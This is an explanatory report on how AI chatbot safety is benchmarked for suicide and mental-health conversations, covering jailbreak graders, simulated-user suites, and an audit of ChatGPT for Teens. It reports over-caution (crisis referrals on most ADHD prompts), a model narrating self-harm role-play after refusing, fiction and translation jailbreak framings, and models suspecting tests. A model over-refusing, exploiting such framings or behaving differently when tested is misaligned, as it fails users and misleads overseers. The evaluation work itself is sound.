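Choosing a different grader can make a framing effect appear or disappear. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 general harmful requests to three small open models, both plainly and with eight kinds of jailbreak. One of these placed the request inside a layered science-fiction story. Combining their results for the three models gives these rates:

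| Grader | Plain requests judged harmful | Story requests judged harmful | Framing effect in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 12.7% | 66.0% | +53.3 |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 1.3% | 0% | −1.3 |
| Language model with StrongREJECT's instructions | 8.0% | 37.3% | +29.3 |

A researcher could therefore report that fiction is very dangerous, moderately dangerous or completely safe. Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so they could not tell which grader was wrong. They suggested that the graders may respond differently to narrative text. A grader that treats stories as harmless will pass any model that puts harmful instructions in a story, and the same could happen with ceremonial language.

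The scores differed most for requests translated into languages that appear rarely in training data. The keyword rule counted 96.0% of these as successful jailbreaks, compared with 2.7% for the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers looked at 50 of one model's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

### Simulated users and clinicians' rubrics

A good reply to a person in crisis has to offer help as well as withhold harmful information, so newer test suites score both. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Spring Health, a mental-health company. A language model plays 100 users, each of whom has two conversations of up to 30 turns. Clinicians set the mix at 30 users with high suicide risk, 30 with medium, 30 with low and 10 with none.

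A second model then judges each conversation by answering up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. It rates whether the chatbot detected possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human care, responded supportively and stayed within the limits of an AI. Because each question concerns one behaviour, a poor rating points to a particular mistake. Belli and colleagues ran the test on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and published 20 percentages for each model instead of a single score.

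Spring Health nevertheless advertises a single score of 82 for its own AI and says it reached that score through repeated improvement. The 100 users are public and never change, and Belli and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could fit a product to them, though the gain may be real.

The largest recent comparison is *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations and a checklist for each one, with about ten items weighted from 1 to 20 by importance. A model's score is the weighted share of items that its final reply satisfies. Of the 25 models tested, Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest with 88.4%, the median was 71.4% and Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest with 41.2%. Replies that clinicians had revised scored 98.7%.

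A reply can get a high score despite a serious omission. The weights in a typical checklist add up to 120, so a reply that missed just one item of maximum weight would still score 83%.

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping, a gap that a test counting refusals would miss. The median model satisfied 94.5% of the items about avoiding harmful content but only 46.0% of those about calming the situation. When models met every item for recognising the crisis, they still missed at least one recommended resource or safety step in 35.3% of conversations. Of the replies with such an omission, 18% did not point to any human help.

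The company mpathic found a similar split between models. Fifty clinicians designed its 300 role-plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, while GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough, GeekWire reported.

### Can a model grade these conversations?

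All of these suites need a way to grade long replies cheaply. VERA-MH and DistressBench use language models for this. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a separate validation study of VERA-MH, found that clinicians who rated the same conversations agreed with one another at 0.77 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The language model judge agreed with the clinicians about as closely.

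Rein and colleagues used a panel of three models to judge replies and took the majority verdict. The panel agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (Cohen's kappa of 0.73 and 0.64). One of the three judges, Llama 4 Maverick, came last in the test itself and met only 20% of the items for recognising a crisis. This weakness matters less in a judge, because checking a reply against a written item is easier than noticing a crisis without a prompt.

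Good agreement among judges shows that they apply a checklist consistently, but the checklist itself may still be wrong. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some gave priority to safety and others to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. A detailed checklist settles such disagreements in advance by adopting its writers' priorities.

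### Do any of the suites vary the framing?

Most of these suites vary the user more than the framing. VERA-MH changes the user's age, isolation and level of risk, and DistressBench covers 23 kinds of crisis. *K-Bench* (2026), another suite with simulated conversations, covers suicide, self-harm, substance misuse and domestic violence. None appears to have a category for ritual or religious requests, or to pair a plain request with one framed as fiction.

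Two other tests come closer to covering ritual prompts. mpathic's separate eating-disorder test includes warning signs presented as dieting, discipline or fitness. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,003 indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm and distress, many from Singapore, in settings including counselling chats, forum posts and searches. It covers cultural differences that American test suites miss, but each item is a single message, so it can't reproduce a conversation that gradually turns into a ceremony.

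Peart and colleagues ran the cleanest comparison, though they varied where the warning signs appear, not how a request is framed. They worked with three mental-health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user asks for help with everyday tasks over 21 turns and gives five signs of trouble. The researchers either put all five signs in the last message or spread them across the conversation, then compared the model's reply with the support workers' standard.

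| Models | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

The signs were the same in both versions, so the drop must come from how the user disclosed them. It was very large for four of the six models. Those models may respond to a person who mentions poor sleep while asking for a recipe just as they would to anyone else who wants a recipe. Current models can do far better, as the Claude results show, though even Opus 5 fell short in 13% of the spread-out conversations.

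Peart and colleagues wrote every user message in advance, which makes models easy to compare but prevents the user from accepting an unexpected offer. In The Atlantic's conversations, ChatGPT raised the idea of injury unprompted, so a ritual test needs a simulated user who can accept such a suggestion. VERA-MH already simulates users, and adapting it would only require writing a few who are curious about an ancient god. Belli and colleagues put the cost of testing one company's model at about $220.

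### Harmless requests and over-refusal

A test made only of harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, so testers also have to include harmless requests that look dangerous and report both results. Suppose a test has 100 requests for harmful instructions inside a story and 100 ordinary requests for sad or violent fiction. A model that refuses everything gives no harmful instructions but also refuses all 100 ordinary requests. A model that gives harmful instructions twice and refuses five ordinary requests has a worse safety score, yet most people would find it far more useful. Testers need both numbers to judge whether two failures are acceptable, and they could reasonably disagree.

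Since OpenAI moved to safe completion, a model can agree to write a story and then make it too vague for the writer to use. Counting refusals would miss this, so a grader would also have to check that the scene does what the writer wanted and leaves out the dangerous part.

The suicide test suites only partly check for false alarms. VERA-MH includes ten users with no risk, and its judge marks a chatbot down for flagging their harmless remarks. But these users don't appear to include novelists with grim plots, and they produce only 20 conversations. A chatbot that wrongly raised an alarm in about 14% of such conversations would still have a 5% chance of raising none in all 20.

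Fiction can also be about the user. In Axios' *Study* (2026), an article about improvements in how chatbots identify suicide risk, the researcher Schwettmann described a friend who had shared "suicide fiction" that Claude had been writing, which included a prediction of how Schwettmann might react. Clues like a real friend's name in a story should make a chatbot stop and ask, and a good over-refusal test would include stories with and without them.

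### The audit of ChatGPT for Teens

Benchmarks mostly test models through the API. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested the product itself, with accounts registered to teenagers. The advocacy group is behind the Youth AI Safety Institute, whose "Unacceptable Risk" rating came from this audit. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between July 13 and August 17 and the rest after OpenAI had launched the teen version, between August 25 and September 28.

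Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The testers then recorded what ChatGPT offered in reply:

| Reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the three | 77% | 74% |
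| Encouragement to speak to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT therefore missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. With 201 prompts, the 95% interval for that figure is about 20% to 32%, so chance does not explain the shortfall. It is less clear whether the launch made things worse. If the two rounds are treated as independent samples, chance could easily explain the fall in the referral rate from 77% to 74%, but the fall in hotline referrals from 33% to 23% is probably real.

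Common Sense Media did not count advice to talk to a trusted adult as a referral. If it had, the referral rate after the launch would have been at least 94%. A parent may be the right person for many 13-year-olds to talk to, but not for one who is afraid of a parent, and a parent can't replace a hotline when the danger is immediate.

The audit set a threshold of 95% for five severe kinds of harm, and ChatGPT missed it on three: suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, and beliefs that reflect an impaired sense of reality. For suicide and self-harm, it offered some resource in 88% of the relevant replies both before and after the launch, but hotline referrals fell from 88% to 77%. Hotline referrals also fell for depression, from 63% to 3%, but rose for substance use, from 4% to 58%.

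ChatGPT also asked questions much less often. Before the launch, nearly all its replies to the crisis prompts included at least one, often to check whether the user was safe at that moment. Afterwards, only 13% did. In one conversation, a tester described signs of psychosis, then claimed to be joking and told ChatGPT to forget what they had said. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, but still recommended talking to an adult. Users can apparently erase the history that OpenAI's newer safeguards are meant to carry forward.

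In Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, both before and after the launch. It generally gave no instructions for self-harm, even though one of the testers' personas responded to refusals by presenting the request as schoolwork and then as a household question. This is encouraging evidence that the protections can withstand such pretexts, but Common Sense Media did not report a separate failure rate for them.

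ChatGPT was less reliable with violent role-play. When a tester proposed a scene in which a character threatened to harm herself, ChatGPT declined, then began narrating the scene in the first person in the next sentence. A keyword search would have counted this reply as a refusal. OpenAI's rules for teenagers forbid such first-person role-play even when the scene is not graphic.

The audit also found some over-caution. The psychiatrists judged that none of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT provided crisis resources for 27 of them. Teenagers who see referrals with every answer may stop reading them.

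### The dispute over parental alerts

The testers' new parent-linked accounts produced no alerts, even after explicit conversations that lasted up to an hour. In the rest of the audit, the testers received four alerts, including one that came three hours after the first serious disclosure and another that came three days after. All four came from accounts with weeks of test conversations, so Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend more on a long history than on how serious a message is.

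OpenAI gave Common Sense Media a simpler explanation, which it has since added to a help page: alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. An account with weeks of conversations would also have been linked for weeks, so the four alerts fit either explanation. They also came from paid accounts, whereas the new accounts were free. The best evidence against OpenAI's explanation is that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours and still produced no alert. Common Sense Media did not report how many, so it is hard to judge how much of its finding the delay explains. Either way, a parent who linked an account during a crisis before the help page was updated would not have known about the delay.

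OpenAI disputed other findings as well, telling Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that its own larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18. The audit's findings and OpenAI's claim could both be true, because the audit used prompts chosen by psychiatrists and OpenAI counted what real teenagers saw. The article gives no rate, so the increase could also reflect more teenage users or more conversations about distress.

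The testers also found that accounts registered to 19-year-olds did not switch to the teen version during seven days of testing, even after the user claimed to be 13. OpenAI said its system can take up to two weeks to estimate an age and adds some protections in the meantime, so this part of the audit was probably too short.

Common Sense Media acknowledged that it had not measured how well its raters agreed and could not separate the effect of the teen settings from other changes to the model. Its funding could also bias its ratings. The Youth AI Safety Institute discloses that it takes funding from companies whose products it tests, and claims full editorial independence. OpenAI is one of the group's funders, according to *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. If that money had influenced the result, the rating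 would probably have been more favorable than "Unacceptable Risk". The group also campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology, which could make its ratings harsher.

### How many tests a safety claim needs

A tester who sees no harmful replies has not shown that there are none. If a chatbot fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record:

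p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 60 trials, this is about 4.9%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

VERA-MH's 30 high-risk users have two conversations each, 60 in total. If both conversations with each user always turned out the same way, the test would have only 30 independent trials and the limit would rise to 9.5%. Even the last row allows for many harmful replies at ChatGPT's size. If the chatbot gave a harmful reply to 0.1% of the roughly 1.35 million people who show explicit signs of suicidal intent each week, 1,350 people would receive one.

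Comparing two framings can take hundreds of requests. If a model fails on 3% of plain requests and 8% of ritual ones, a tester would need about 320 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or somewhat fewer with matched pairs. The pretext tests on self-harm used ten or twenty prompts, too few to reliably detect a difference of that size.

Repeating the same request tests whether a model that refuses once will keep refusing. In Nguyen and colleagues' main test, Llama 2 refused all 50 plain requests. When they sent each request 100 times without changing a word, the StrongREJECT grader flagged at least one reply as harmful for half of the requests. A failure rate of only 0.7% per attempt would produce that result. A small error in the grader would also produce it, because a grader that wrongly flags 1% of safe replies has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in every 100.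 Testers who search many replies for failures should therefore have a person read the flagged ones.

### Changing products and suspicious models

Test results can go out of date, however large the sample. OpenAI announced parental alerts about eating disorders on August 18 but did not switch them on until September 10, halfway through the second round of the audit. Belli and colleagues published their comparison in May 2026, and OpenAI has released several newer models since. A developer can also change a system prompt or a classifier without changing the model's name. An outside score therefore applies only to the product as it was on the test dates, and testers have to rerun the same suite with the same grader to find out whether the product has improved.

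Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. During alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts against its developers' wishes, some models have written that they might be in a test. Nobody appears to have measured how often a chatbot suspects that a suicidal user is simulated. The user's writing style could be a clue, since Belli and colleagues had to correct early simulated users who wrote several flawless paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely.

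If a model detects that a user is simulated, this affects test results only if it changes the reply. If it makes the reply more careful, test scores will overstate how safely the model behaves with real people, and adding more simulated users won't fix that. Testers could check for this by making the same conversation more or less realistic and comparing the replies. Developers can also measure failures in real conversations, but outsiders would have to trust their figures or get access to the data.
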